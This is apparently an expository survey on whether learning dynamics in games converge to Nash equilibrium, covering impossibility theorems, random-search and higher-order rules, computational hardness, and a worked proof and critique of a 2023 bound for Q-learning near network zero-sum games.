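*Nash, Conley, and Computation*, by Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove (preprint 2022, journal publication 2023), drops the restriction on information, so the players may know every payoff in the game. Its theorem requires only that the current strategies alone determine what happens next and that the path varies continuously with its starting point.

Milionis and colleagues define convergence through chain recurrence, an idea from the mathematician Charles Conley. A profile is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with the help of occasional nudges, however small those nudges must be. Rest points, cycles, and rings of rest points joined by paths all qualify. Conley proved that every such system has a Lyapunov function that falls along each path outside the chain recurrent set, so in the long run play approaches that set. Milionis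 and colleagues count dynamics as converging to Nash equilibrium only if the chain recurrent profiles are exactly the Nash equilibria. This is close to the most demanding grade of Nash-convergence.

Their counterexample is a variant of rock–paper–scissors that Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
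| Row plays A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row plays C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

B does worse than A if the opponent might play A, and C does worse than A if the opponent might play C. Otherwise, B and C do as well as A. A profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when there is no chance that one player plays B while the other plays A, or that both play C. Six of the nine pure profiles qualify: (A, A), (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B) and (C, A). Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one player's action. Every mixture of two neighbours is also an equilibrium, and there are no others, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

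Suppose that some dynamics drew play from every start to this loop and kept nearby play close to it. After a long enough time, all play would be inside a thin tube around the loop. A rubber band lying along the loop could shrink to a point within the space of all strategy profiles, because that space has no holes. The dynamics would eventually carry every stage of that shrinking into the tube. The band would then shrink to a point without leaving the tube, which is impossible because the band circles the hole in the middle of the ring-shaped tube.

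Milionis and colleagues make this rigorous with the Conley index, an algebraic description of a set and of how play enters and leaves its surroundings. For a set that attracts all nearby play, the index reduces to a count of pieces and holes. They prove that if this index differs from that of the whole strategy space, some starting points never approach the set. The loop and the strategy space each have one piece, but only the loop has a hole. So if the loop attracts nearby play and the dynamics can also run backwards in time, this game must have a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium.

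Play can still reach a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. Biggar and colleagues point out that this happens under a very simple rule, which fixes one equilibrium on the loop and moves play straight towards it from everywhere. However, play that starts at or very near any other equilibrium then leaves for the chosen one. The theorem excludes dynamics for which the loop as a whole attracts everything, but a single point on the loop can still attract everything.

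### The approximate version

Milionis and colleagues prove that for a set of games of positive measure, no deterministic, memoryless dynamics converge to the ε-approximate equilibria. Convergence again has the strict meaning that the chain recurrent profiles are exactly the ε-approximate equilibria. Because the set has positive measure, randomly drawn payoffs have a non-zero chance of producing such a game. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the paper's computations support the result for ε up to about 0.09.

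In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, the approximate equilibria for small ε form a tube around the loop of exact equilibria, and the tube still has a hole. For example, when each player mixes evenly over all three actions, each could gain 0.11 on the scaled payoffs by switching actions, so that profile stays outside the tube until ε reaches 0.11. The computations show that the hole remains up to at least ε = 0.09 and has closed by 0.12.

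A small change to all 18 payoffs usually breaks the loop of exact equilibria into a few isolated points. But if the change is much smaller than ε, the approximate equilibria still form a ring, so the approximate theorem covers a set of games of positive measure, even though the exact theorem depends on a rare coincidence among payoffs.

By the rubber-band argument, no rule of this kind can both bring play from every start into the region where nobody can gain more than ε and prevent play from ever leaving it. The theorem still allows a rule that brings all play to a smaller part of the ring, such as a region around one equilibrium. In a slightly altered game with isolated equilibria, the straight-line rule takes every path to an exact equilibrium, but some paths that start elsewhere on the ring first cross the hole, where a player could gain more than ε, and then return.

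### Random search

Both impossibility theorems assume that players' current strategies determine how those strategies change next, so learning rules that use randomness can avoid them. Players can try actions at random until they reach an equilibrium and then stop. However, no single player can recognise an equilibrium, because each can check only their own payoffs.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, studied how much players need to remember to reach equilibrium. Each player sees everyone's actions in every round, knows only their own payoffs, and chooses randomly according to a fixed rule. If players remember only the last round, no such rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. A player who is already making a best reply must stay put, because they cannot rule out that the current profile is the only equilibrium. In one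 of the paper's three-by-three games, whenever exactly one player is playing the equilibrium action, the other is already making a best reply with a different action and so never switches to the equilibrium action.

Players who remember only the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium in any game that has one. A player repeats their last action if no player changed action between those two rounds and their own action was a best reply. Otherwise the player picks an action at random. Once a pure equilibrium has been played twice in a row, no player changes action again, and play eventually reaches this point with probability one. If only one of the h action profiles is an equilibrium, this takes about h² rounds, which is 10,000 for two players with ten actions each and 10²⁰ for ten such players.

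For mixed equilibria, players can remember more rounds. Each player checks whether the last K rounds exactly repeated the K rounds before them, and whether their own action frequencies in that block were close to a best reply to the others' frequencies. If both are true, the player repeats the block forever. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that the players' long-run frequencies then form an approximate equilibrium.

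The proof allows odd outcomes. In matching pennies with payoffs of ±1, guaranteeing a 0.2-approximate equilibrium requires blocks of 40 rounds. A block in which both players choose heads for 20 rounds and tails for 20 passes the test, because each player's frequencies are 50/50. The matcher then wins every round, and the opponent never adjusts. Random play would also take on the order of 10²⁴ rounds to repeat a block of 40 exactly.

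When the equilibria are mixed, recalling a fixed number of past rounds is not enough to make the probabilities in each round approach an approximate equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell obtain this convergence for players with a finite number of internal states, which can store information other than the latest actions.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young designed rules that resemble ordinary learning more closely. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, each player holds a hypothesis about how the opponents play, chooses a nearly best reply to it, frequently tests it against recent actions, and replaces it if it fails. According to Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 discussion, play under such rules is close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time but leaves every neighbourhood of the equilibria infinitely often, so it does not converge even approximately.

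Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, went further by letting players ignore both their opponents' actions and their opponents' payoffs. Period-by-period play under their rules comes arbitrarily close to equilibrium behaviour in any finite two-person game. Germano and Lugosi modified the rule so that the players' mixed strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one in general finite games. Their rule achieves last-iterate convergence and requires players to see only their own past payoffs, but it is still a random search.

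### Players with internal memory

The 2003 proof also fails if players carry internal state besides their strategies. Suppose that in Jordan's game each player keeps a fast-moving average of their payoffs, uses it to estimate the current trend, and applies the replicator rule to the payoffs expected two time units ahead. Near 50/50, the spiral that grew 38-fold per turn now shrinks by about the same factor. Player 1's strategy still doesn't change when the three players are at 51%, 50% and 50%, as the proof requires. But the averages, as part of the state, add negative entries to the diagonal of the Jacobian, so its eigenvalues no longer have to sum to zero.

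Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, generalise this idea with tools from control engineering. Each player adds a correction to the payoffs in the replicator equation. A filter computes the correction from changes in payoffs, and the correction fades when payoffs are constant, so equilibria remain rest points. They prove that suitable filters exist for any finite game that has an isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, provided the game meets a regularity condition that almost all games satisfy. With these filters, all play that starts near the equilibrium converges to it exponentially fast. The same filters still work if the payoffs change slightly.

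The guarantee is local, so play that starts far from the equilibrium may not converge to it. The filters also have to suit the game. Toonsi and Shamma construct two four-player games with the same payoff matrices and the same mixed equilibrium. In one, the players influence each other in a circle, and in the other they interact in pairs. No learning rule of the general type that Toonsi and Shamma study, whatever its internal states, can make the equilibrium exponentially stable in both games. The two Jacobians differ by an odd number of column swaps, so their determinants have opposite signs, but stability in both games would require the same sign. Players can ignore each other's payoffs while learning, but choosing suitable filters requires some knowledge of the game.

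When two players each earn 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, a 50/50 mix by both is an equilibrium, but under ordinary learning any imbalance grows until they agree on one action. Toonsi and Shamma prove that if both players use a replicator or gradient rule, the filters can hold this mix in place only if they are unstable, meaning their internal values can grow without limit. In their example, a player with such a filter faces constant payoffs of 1 for one action and 0 for the other, and ends up always choosing the action that pays 0. Equilibria that use every action in network zero-sum games don't need unstable filters, at least with a gradient rule. When players see only their own realised payoffs, Toonsi and Shamma prove convergence only with positive probability.

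### Convergent rules that are too hard to compute

The Kohlberg–Mertens game is degenerate, meaning that its payoffs contain coincidences that a random game almost never has. Biggar and colleagues show that convergent dynamics always exist in two-player non-degenerate games, and they describe two kinds. The first is the straight-line rule. The second uses all the equilibria, of which a non-degenerate game has an odd number. It orders them along one direction and places a wall through every second one, which divides the strategy space into slabs. Play on a wall moves toward the wall's equilibrium, and play inside a slab moves toward the slab's equilibrium, with the direction changing gradually near the walls.

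To follow either rule, the players must already know where the equilibria are. Biggar and colleagues ask instead for rules that are locally tractable, meaning the players can compute the next step from any profile in polynomial time (time that grows at most as a power of the size of the game). Finding a Nash equilibrium defines a class of problems called PPAD, and few computer scientists expect PPAD to equal P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

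If the straight-line rule were locally tractable, a single step from any profile would give a line that contains an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show how to find the equilibria on a given line in polynomial time, so P would equal PPAD. Their argument for the slab rule uses the step at a random profile. This step points straight at the equilibrium if the game has only one, and almost surely points at none of them if it has several. If the step could be computed efficiently, it would give a fast randomised test of whether an equilibrium is unique. That problem is NP-hard, so NP would equal RP, the class of problems that such tests can solve.

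They also prove that if a rule has a Lyapunov function that measures its progress towards equilibrium, and both the rule and the function are locally tractable, then finding a Nash equilibrium becomes a search that improves a score at every step. PPAD would then equal its subclass CLS, which is also thought unlikely.

Their Impossibility Conjecture drops the assumption of a Lyapunov function and states that if a locally tractable dynamic converges to Nash equilibria in every game, then P = PPAD. They consider it very plausible, mainly because decades of searching have produced no such dynamic. It is hard to prove because a dynamic whose steps are easy to compute could still need exponentially many of them to converge. Following such a dynamic would not be a fast way to find an equilibrium.

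A contest called the Proving Game makes the difficulty precise. Alice claims to have a convergent dynamic for some game. Bob may ask her for the next step from each of polynomially many profiles, and he wins if he can then produce a good approximate equilibrium or if her answers fit no convergent dynamic. Alice answers with tiny steps in the direction given by a standard rule that shifts probability towards actions with above-average payoffs. Bob could have computed these steps himself, so he learns nothing from them.

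Alice must still show that a convergent dynamic agrees with her answers. She defines one that jumps straight to a fixed equilibrium from every point outside tiny balls around Bob's profiles. Inside the balls, the dynamic blends this jump with her answers. If play could cycle among the balls, an equilibrium would lie extremely close to a line through points that Bob already knows, and he could have used that line to find an approximate equilibrium. Alice therefore has a winning strategy, provided that P and PPAD differ.

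The Proving Game models black-box proofs, which query a dynamic without examining how it is computed. According to Biggar and colleagues, all the proofs in this line of work have been black-box. A proof that analysed the computation could still succeed, but they expect it would need new methods that treat algorithms as topological objects.

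## Games close to zero-sum: the 2023 theorem and its proof

The impossibility theorems apply to rules that must work in every game, so strong guarantees are still possible for particular kinds of game. Hussain and colleagues prove one for Q-learning in games close to a network zero-sum game. Their proof follows the approach that Candogan and colleagues used near potential games. It starts from a game where learning is known to converge, then works out how much a small change in payoffs can disrupt that convergence.

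### Why network zero-sum games come first

Q-learning is known to converge to a single QRE in network zero-sum games. A link may favour both of its players or neither, as long as the total payoff across the network is zero. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) also notes that convergence doesn't require each link to be zero-sum.

The Nash equilibria of these games are much less orderly. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with players in a row, each choosing heads or tails. A player earns 1 for matching the next player and 1 for differing from the previous one, and loses 1 for each failure. A dummy player at the front always shows heads, and one at the back always shows tails. With three real players in between, the first and third do best with tails. The middle player then earns zero from either choice, so each mix of heads and tails gives a different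 equilibrium. If the middle player shows heads with probability h, the first player earns 2 − 2h and the third earns 2h.

With no exploration, learning can end at any of these equilibria. In 100 runs of a seven-player version, the even-numbered players finished at a different mix each time. When all players explore at the same positive rate, there is only one QRE. In the three-player game, the middle player mixes 50/50 there, and the first and third earn the same amount. Every player has to explore for the outcome to be unique. When only the first three of the seven players explored, the fourth and sixth still finished at different mixes from run to run.

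The guaranteed region is centred on the QRE, which is unique. The row game has more than one Nash equilibrium, so a region around "the" Nash equilibrium would not be well defined there.

### What the theorem states

Take a network zero-sum game Z with N players, each with a positive exploration rate T_k, and let p be its QRE. Take a second game G with the same players and actions whose maximum pairwise difference from Z is below δ, so that no single-player gain differs by δ or more between the two. If the players of G follow the Q-learning equation, then in the long run

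D(p‖x) ≤ Nδ / T_min

where x is current play and T_min is the lowest exploration rate. Halving δ halves the bound, and so does doubling everyone's exploration. Players who explore more respond less to payoffs, and therefore less to errors in payoffs.

The centre p is the QRE of the idealised game Z, and G may have a different QRE or several. G need not be a network game. The printed theorem states the long-run bound as a limit, but the divergence may oscillate forever and have no limit. The proof instead bounds the upper limit, which means that for any positive margin, the divergence eventually stays below the bound plus that margin. Every action must also start with positive probability, since otherwise D(p‖x) is infinite at all times.

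### The proof, line by line

The proof tracks how D(p‖x) changes over time. Let r_k(x) be the list of payoffs that player k's actions earn in G against the others' current play, and let z_k(x) be the same list for Z. A dot between two lists means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results.

**The derivative.** The only part of player k's divergence that moves is −Σ p_ki ln x_ki. Differentiating it and putting in the Q-learning equation gives

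dD(p_k‖x_k)/dt = (x_k − p_k) · [ r_k(x) − T_k ln x_k ]

**The δ for each player.** The product (x_k − p_k) · r_k(x) is what player k earns with x_k minus what p_k would earn against the same opponents. That is a single-player gain, which is exactly what the maximum pairwise difference compares. Replacing r_k by z_k therefore changes it by at most δ:

dD(p_k‖x_k)/dt ≤ δ + (x_k − p_k) · [ z_k(x) − T_k ln x_k ]

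**The equilibrium condition.** At the QRE of Z, the softmax rule makes z_ki(p) − T_k ln p_ki the same number for every action i. The entries of x_k − p_k add up to zero, so their product with a constant list is zero, and subtracting it changes nothing. What remains splits into a payoff part and an exploration part:

dD(p_k‖x_k)/dt ≤ δ + (x_k − p_k) · [ z_k(x) − z_k(p) ] − T_k [ D(p_k‖x_k) + D(x_k‖p_k) ]

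The last bracket appears because (x_k − p_k) · (ln x_k − ln p_k) equals the sum of the two KL divergences.

**The cross term.** Summed over the players, the middle terms contain the total payoff of Z when everyone plays x and the total when everyone plays p, both of which are zero. They also contain mixed terms, in which one player uses x against neighbours who use p, or the reverse. Leonardos and colleagues show that the mixed terms cancel by rewriting Z so that each link has a constant sum. This also follows from a coin-toss argument. Suppose each player tosses a fair coin to choose between x and p. Each linked pair then plays (x, x), (x, p), (p, x) and (p, p) with probability ¼ each, so the expected total payoff is a quarter of the sum of the x total, the p total and the mixed terms. The expected total is zero, as it is for any strategies, and the x and p totals are zero, so the mixed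 terms add up to zero.

This step requires payoffs to come from interactions between pairs of players. In a general three-player zero-sum game, a payoff depends on three random choices at once, and the mixed terms need not cancel. Chaos is therefore possible, and Sanders and colleagues found it in such games.

The same cancellation proves that Z has only one QRE. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, subtracts the softmax conditions of two supposed QREs, p and q. The payoff terms cancel as above, leaving T times the sum of the divergences between p and q equal to zero, so p = q.

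**The pull of exploration.** After the cancellation, only two forces are left:

dD(p‖x)/dt ≤ Nδ − T_min [ D(p‖x) + D(x‖p) ]

The payoff error can push play away from p at a rate of at most Nδ. Exploration pulls play back, more strongly the farther play is from p.

Let S be the set of profiles where the sum of the two divergences is at most Nδ/T_min. Outside S, D(p‖x) falls, and because the distance between the games is assumed to be strictly below δ, its rate of fall stays above some positive number. Since D can't fall below zero, play must reach S in finite time. Inside S, D(p‖x) is at most the sum of the two divergences, and so at most Nδ/T_min. Play may leave S again, but D starts to fall as soon as it does, so D never rises above the bound again.

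Near a potential game, the set that play stays in could be much larger than the region it keeps returning to. Here the same number limits both, because the quantity that falls is never larger than the pull that makes it fall. That also gives a rate, which Hussain and colleagues don't state. Dropping D(x‖p) from the inequality and solving it yields

D(p‖x(t)) ≤ Nδ/T_min + D(p‖x(0)) exp(−T_min t)

At T_min = 1, the influence of the starting point halves every 0.7 units of time, and at T_min = 0.1 every 7 units.

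### What the proof uses and what it leaves open

Inside S, the error term may outweigh the pull, so the inequality doesn't determine whether D rises or falls, and the proof doesn't establish how play moves there. The point p is generally not a rest point of learning in G. Play that starts at a QRE of G stays there, so the theorem implies that every QRE of G lies within the bound.

The argument compares the two games at each instant, so G may change while the players learn, for instance because of noise in the payoffs, as long as it always stays within δ of Z. This is a strength, because a theorem about convergence to a fixed point would be of little use when the point keeps moving.

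Other assumptions are more restrictive. The theorem concerns the continuous-time equation, which ignores step size and sampling noise and puts all players on the same timescale. If players explore at different rates, a shared timescale requires each player's memory loss α to be proportional to their T. If all players have the same α, the less exploratory ones move faster. The bound still holds in that case with the sum of the T_k D(p_k‖x_k) in place of D, and the same steps bring that sum down to Nδ.

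In a weighted network zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero only after each player's payoff is multiplied by a fixed positive weight. Hussain and colleagues leave these games to future work, but the extension looks short. Leonardos and colleagues proved that the cross term also vanishes with weights. Weighting each player's divergence in the same way gives a long-run bound of δ times the sum of the weights, divided by T_min.

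### Finding a zero-sum game nearby

Applying the theorem to a given game requires finding Z. For network games, Hussain and colleagues do this by quadratic programming, minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints. The unknowns are two payoff tables for each link, one for each player on it, and the function to minimise is the sum of the squared differences between these tables and the original ones. The two payoffs in every cell must add up to a constant for that link, and the constants must add up to zero over the network. Yang Cai and colleagues had shown in 2016 that every network zero-sum game can be written in this form without changing anyone's payoffs.

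The problem can be solved by hand. If a cell pays a to one player and b to the other, the solution pays them (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, plus constants that do not affect any gain. For two players, this is the zero-sum part of a known split of any game into a zero-sum game and a game in which both players earn the same. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) describes the split, and *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) treats the zero-sum games as a subspace of all games and projects orthogonally onto it.

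The quadratic programme finds the zero-sum game nearest in squared payoffs, but the theorem measures distance in gains, and the two measures can give very different results. Suppose each of two players can pay 1 to give the other 2. Refusing to pay gains a player exactly 1, whatever the other does. Refusing also gains exactly 1 in a zero-sum game where a player who refuses takes 1 from the other. The maximum pairwise difference between the two games is therefore zero, and Q-learning behaves identically in them. The quadratic programme instead returns a game where refusing gains 1.5, which is at distance 0.5 from the original. At T = 1, players in the original game pay 27% of the time, while the centre of the predicted region is at 18%.

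*Flows and Decompositions of Games* traces the trouble to the split into zero-sum and identical-interest parts, which doesn't separate payoffs that affect decisions from payoffs that don't, such as a gift whose size depends only on what the other player does. As a result, the programme is used to match both kinds.

In a two-by-two game, the smallest possible distance has a simple formula. Add the two players' payoffs in each cell, take the difference between the sums on the two diagonals, and divide by four. Three examples show how it compares with the distance to the programme's answer:

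| Game | Distance to the programme's zero-sum game | Smallest distance to any zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 to give the other 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Matching pennies, but the matcher wins 1.1 on heads | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Kianercy and Galstyan's prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0.5 |

In larger games the smallest distance can be found with a linear programme. The discrepancy in a player's gain is a sum over the player's neighbours, and each neighbour's worst action can be found separately, so the number of constraints grows with the number of links and actions, not with the much larger number of profiles. The guarantee is proportional to δ, so a smaller δ makes it tighter. The theorem also holds for every zero-sum game at once, so if several are close, play must end up in the overlap of all their regions.

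Hussain and colleagues also get δ from their programme in another way. They prove that if no payoff in player k's tables changes by more than δ/(2 n_k m_k), where n_k is the number of k's actions and m_k the total number of actions of k's neighbours, then the distance is at most δ. A second version uses a matrix norm. Both bounds are valid but loose. In the game of paying 1 to give 2, the largest change is 1 and the formula gives δ = 8, while the exact distance is 0.5 and the largest possible gain is 1. The bounds are loose because one step replaces a weighted average over a player's actions with a plain sum. Keeping the average shows that a payoff change of e changes any gain by at most 2e for each neighbour, which is 2 in this example.

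The programme also requires G to be a network game in which each link has payoffs for both players it connects, although the theorem doesn't require this. Hussain and colleagues describe this as a limitation of the method because it excludes games in which influence runs only one way.

### The price of exploration

More exploration shrinks the region but also moves its centre away from Nash equilibrium. At a very high T, the region is tiny and surrounds a profile in which everyone plays at random.

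At any QRE, a player with n actions can gain at most T ln n by deviating. Hussain and colleagues derive this bound from the more general result that a Nash equilibrium of one game is a δ-approximate equilibrium of any game at distance δ, because a player who gains nothing by deviating in the first can gain at most δ in the second. A QRE is an exact Nash equilibrium of the modified game that adds entropy, weighted by T, to each player's payoff, and that game is at most T ln n away from the original.

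A softmax player loses most when one action is best and all the others are equally worse. The loss is then 0.28T for two actions and 1.10T for ten, while the bound T ln n gives 0.69T and 2.30T. The bound is therefore a little more than twice the true maximum for small games, but both are proportional to T.

Hussain and colleagues don't combine the two effects into one statement about payoffs, but doing so takes only a few steps. Let all players explore at the same rate T.

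1. The centre p is a (T ln n)-approximate Nash equilibrium of Z, and gains in G differ from those in Z by at most δ. So p is a (δ + T ln n)-approximate equilibrium of G.
2. Play ends up within a KL divergence of Nδ/T of p. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, turns this into a distance between probabilities: the probability that player k's strategy gives to any set of actions differs from p's by at most √(D(p_k‖x_k)/2).
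3. If each player's payoffs in G span a range of R, the gain from deviating at x exceeds the gain at p by at most 2R times the sum of these differences over the players. That sum is at most √(N/2) × √(Nδ/T).

In the long run, then, no player can gain more than

δ + T ln n + C √(Nδ/T), with C = R√(2N)

The second term rises with T and the third falls. Their sum is smallest at

T = ( C² Nδ / (4 ln² n) )^(1/3)

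For a given C, the best exploration rate T grows as the cube root of Nδ. Since C grows as √N, the best T grows as N^(2/3) when players are added and payoffs keep the same range. At the best T, the third term is twice the second, so the total is δ + 3T ln n.

For two players with two actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, C is 4 and the numbers are:

| Distance δ from a zero-sum game | Best exploration rate T | Largest possible gain from deviating, by this bound |
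|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

No deviation can gain more than 2 in such a game, so the bound is uninformative once δ reaches about 0.05. Setting T too low or too high loosens the bound. At δ = 0.001, it is 0.84 for T = 0.05 and 0.87 for T = 1. The total shrinks only as the cube root of δ, so halving it requires a δ eight times smaller. These are upper bounds, and the square root in step 2 probably loosens them considerably, so actual play may be much closer to equilibrium than the table suggests. The bound is tightest when all players use the same T, because with unequal rates the highest T enters the second term and the lowest enters the third.

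When δ is exactly zero, the only remaining trade-off is the time that learning takes. Ma studies network zero-sum games that run through a fixed number of stages with changing states, and similarly splits the gain from deviating into a gap from the QRE, a square root of the KL divergence and a term for entropy. In these games the first two terms shrink towards zero as learning continues, so players can reach the accuracy they want by setting T in proportion to it and learning for longer. The number of updates grows roughly as one over the target accuracy. Ma's rule assumes that players know the payoffs and the state transitions and see one another's strategies. When the game isn't zero-sum, learning for longer doesn't help in the same way, because lowering T enlarges the region in which play may wander.

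### Why the impossibility theorems don't apply

The theorem covers Q-learning, which is deterministic, uncoupled and, when written as an equation for the strategies, memoryless. The impossibility theorems show that no dynamics of this kind converge to Nash equilibrium in every game. The results are consistent because the impossibility proofs use particular games that are far from any network zero-sum game.

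The approximate impossibility theorem in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* uses the Kohlberg–Mertens game and small changes to it. That game's payoffs run from −2 to 1, and its distance from the nearest zero-sum game is 1, a third of the range. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the δ term alone adds 0.33 to the error sum, but the impossibility theorem holds only up to about ε = 0.09. For the error sum to fall to 0.09, a two-player game with three actions would have to lie within about 0.00001 of a zero-sum one.

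Jordan's game, on which Hart and Mas-Colell based their proof, is just as far from zero-sum. Its distance from the nearest network zero-sum game is 1, which is also the most any player could gain by deviating, so the bound is uninformative there. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem also concerns exact Nash equilibria, which Q-learning with positive exploration generally does not reach.

Distance is only part of the explanation. The proof in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* depends on the hole in the ring of approximate equilibria. The 2023 theorem confines play to the profiles x within a fixed KL divergence D(p‖x) of one point p. Because D(p‖x) is convex in x, this set is convex and so has no hole.

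## How the 2023 theorem was tested, and how large its neighbourhood is

Hussain and colleagues ran Q-learning in games with three and ten players to see whether play stays near the QRE of a nearby zero-sum game. Every player has two actions, so the probability of the first action fully describes a player's strategy. They plotted these probabilities but gave no figures for how far play strayed from the QRE. They didn't estimate Lyapunov exponents or use any other test for chaos.

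### Three players in a chain

The smallest game is a chain of three players, in which the middle player plays against both ends and the ends play only against the middle. Hussain and colleagues generated a zero-sum game on this chain and ran Q-learning to find its QRE at T = 0.75. They then altered the payoffs to make five nearby games, once with δ at most 0.75 and once with δ at most 2. In every altered game, play settled at a point near the original QRE, but farther from it at the larger δ.

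In this experiment the equilibrium moves, but play does not keep moving around it. The chain could hardly have produced such motion. When players have two actions, a player's gain from switching depends linearly on each neighbour's probability of choosing a given action. On a zero-sum link, the two players respond to each other with equal strength and opposite sign. Small payoff changes make the strengths unequal but leave the signs opposite. In a network without closed loops, such as a chain, suitable weights on the players can cancel these differences on every link. The altered game is then a weighted network zero-sum game, apart from payoffs that affect nobody's gains, and Leonardos and colleagues proved that Q-learning converges in such games. The argument could fail only if a payoff change were large enough to reverse a sign.

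Hussain and colleagues also ran the chain with changing payoffs, adding noise to the payoff tables every 50 steps while keeping the game within δ = 0.75, 2 or 3 of the zero-sum one. Play never came to rest, because the point it was moving towards kept jumping. It remained around the original QRE and spread out more as δ grew. This fits the theorem, which also covers payoffs that change within δ. However, the noise caused this motion, unlike in chaos, where the players' own responses to one another keep play moving.

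### Ten players

For a larger test, Hussain and colleagues built a zero-sum network of ten players and 100 altered versions of it for each of four limits on δ (2, 3, 5 and 9). They ran each game for a million steps at T = 0.75 and plotted the final strategies, which lie around the zero-sum game's QRE.

Recording only the final profile of each game shows how much outcomes vary between games, but not whether play was still moving or how far it had strayed earlier. Random payoff changes are also a mild test, because the theorem covers even the worst game within δ, while random changes to many separate payoffs partly cancel.

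### What the bound allows

The theorem limits the KL divergence from the QRE to Nδ/T. With three players, δ = 1 and T = 0.75, the limit is 4. Suppose the QRE is 50/50 for everyone. A player who puts probability q on one action then adds

−½ ln(4q(1 − q))

to the divergence. If all three players deviate equally, each can add 4/3, which allows q to reach 98%. The smaller region S in the proof, to which play keeps returning, allows 95%. About 99.7% of all combinations of the three players' probabilities satisfy the bound.

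When all players deviate equally, each can add δ/T, regardless of the number of players. If only one player deviates, it can use the whole allowance, which here would let it put 99.99% of its probability on one action.

Hussain and colleagues draw the region for networks of 5, 7, 13 and 17 players, at δ = 1 and T = 0.75, as a closed curve around the QRE. Their method works in log-odds, where 98% is about as far from 50% as 99.96% is from 98%, so a curve that looks small can enclose nearly every strategy.

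Part of the looseness comes from δ, which in the experiments is a loose upper limit on a game's distance from the zero-sum game, set by the rule for payoff changes. With two actions per player, the rule allows a player with m neighbours payoff changes of up to δ/(8m), which shift the player's gains by at most δ/4 in total. The games labelled δ = 2 are therefore within 0.5 of the zero-sum game.

The rest comes from the proof, which charges each player the full δ at every moment. But δ is the largest error for a complete change of strategy. If a player's strategy differs from the QRE by a fraction v of the probability, the error is at most δv. By Pinsker's inequality, exploration pulls that player back at a rate of at least 4Tv². For small deviations the error is therefore much smaller than δ. Let J be the sum of the two divergences, D(p‖x) + D(x‖p), over all players. The total error is at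 most (δ/2)√(NJ), and the pull is at least T_min J. The pull is stronger whenever J exceeds Nδ²/(4T_min²), so in the long run

D(p‖x) ≤ Nδ² / (4 T_min²)

Hussain and colleagues don't state this bound, but it needs no new assumptions. It is tighter than theirs whenever δ is below 4T_min, and halving δ cuts it to a quarter. It also lowers the guaranteed limit on how much a player can gain by deviating. For two players with two actions, payoffs between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.001, that limit falls from 0.53 to about 0.09, at an exploration rate of about 0.06.

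The table applies both bounds to the experiments at T = 0.75, assuming a 50/50 QRE and equal deviations by all players. The last column uses the tighter bound and the corrected distance δ/4.

| Stated δ | Experiments | Published bound, Nδ/T | Most that each player can put on one action | The same, by the tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Chain, with and without noise | 3 | 96% | 59% |
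| 2 | Chain, with and without noise; ten players | 8 for the chain, 26.7 for ten players | 99.9% | 72% |
| 3 | Chain with noise; ten players | 12 and 40 | 99.99% | 81% |
| 5 | Ten players | 66.7 | Over 99.99% | 93% |
| 9 | Ten players | 120 | Over 99.99% | 99.7% |

A run could have violated the published bound only if players had ended up with almost pure strategies, so the experiments were very unlikely to contradict the theorem. In the runs Hussain and colleagues observed, play came far closer to equilibrium than their theorem guarantees.

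### The conflict network

The last experiment uses a game that Hussain and colleagues did not build by altering a zero-sum one. In a conflict network, linked players compete for prizes that they may value differently. Three players form a triangle, and each has one payoff table against the next player and another against the previous one. If y is a player's probability of choosing action 2, the published payoffs make the gain from choosing action 2 instead of action 1

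3.5 − 5.6 y(next) + 4.8 y(previous)

The largest possible gain is 8.3. Hussain and colleagues use their quadratic programme to find a nearby zero-sum game, show that it is at most 7.2 away, and run Q-learning at T = 0.35, 0.5 and 2.5.

The theorem's bound is then 21.6/T, which is 61.7, 43.2 and 8.64 at the three rates. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the region fills the whole strategy space at low T. It also nearly fills it at T = 2.5, where each player could still put 99.9% on one action around a 50/50 QRE. Keeping every player below 75% would require a T of about 50, where even a player who could gain 8.3 from the better action would choose it only 54% of the time.

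Hussain and colleagues report that play in the conflict network does not settle at a QRE at low T, and that it moves in a smaller region as T increases. This is their only example of lasting motion without noise, but the motion doesn't follow from the published payoffs and the Q-learning equation. The responses of 5.6 and 4.8 are nearly equal and opposite. Replacing both by 5.2, and 3.5 by 3.1, gives a network zero-sum game and changes no gain by more than 0.4, so the conflict network is 0.4 away from a zero-sum game, much less than 7.2.

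| T | Published bound, with δ = 7.2 | Same formula, with δ = 0.4 | Tighter bound, with δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 61.7 | 3.4 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 43.2 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| 2.5 | 8.64 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

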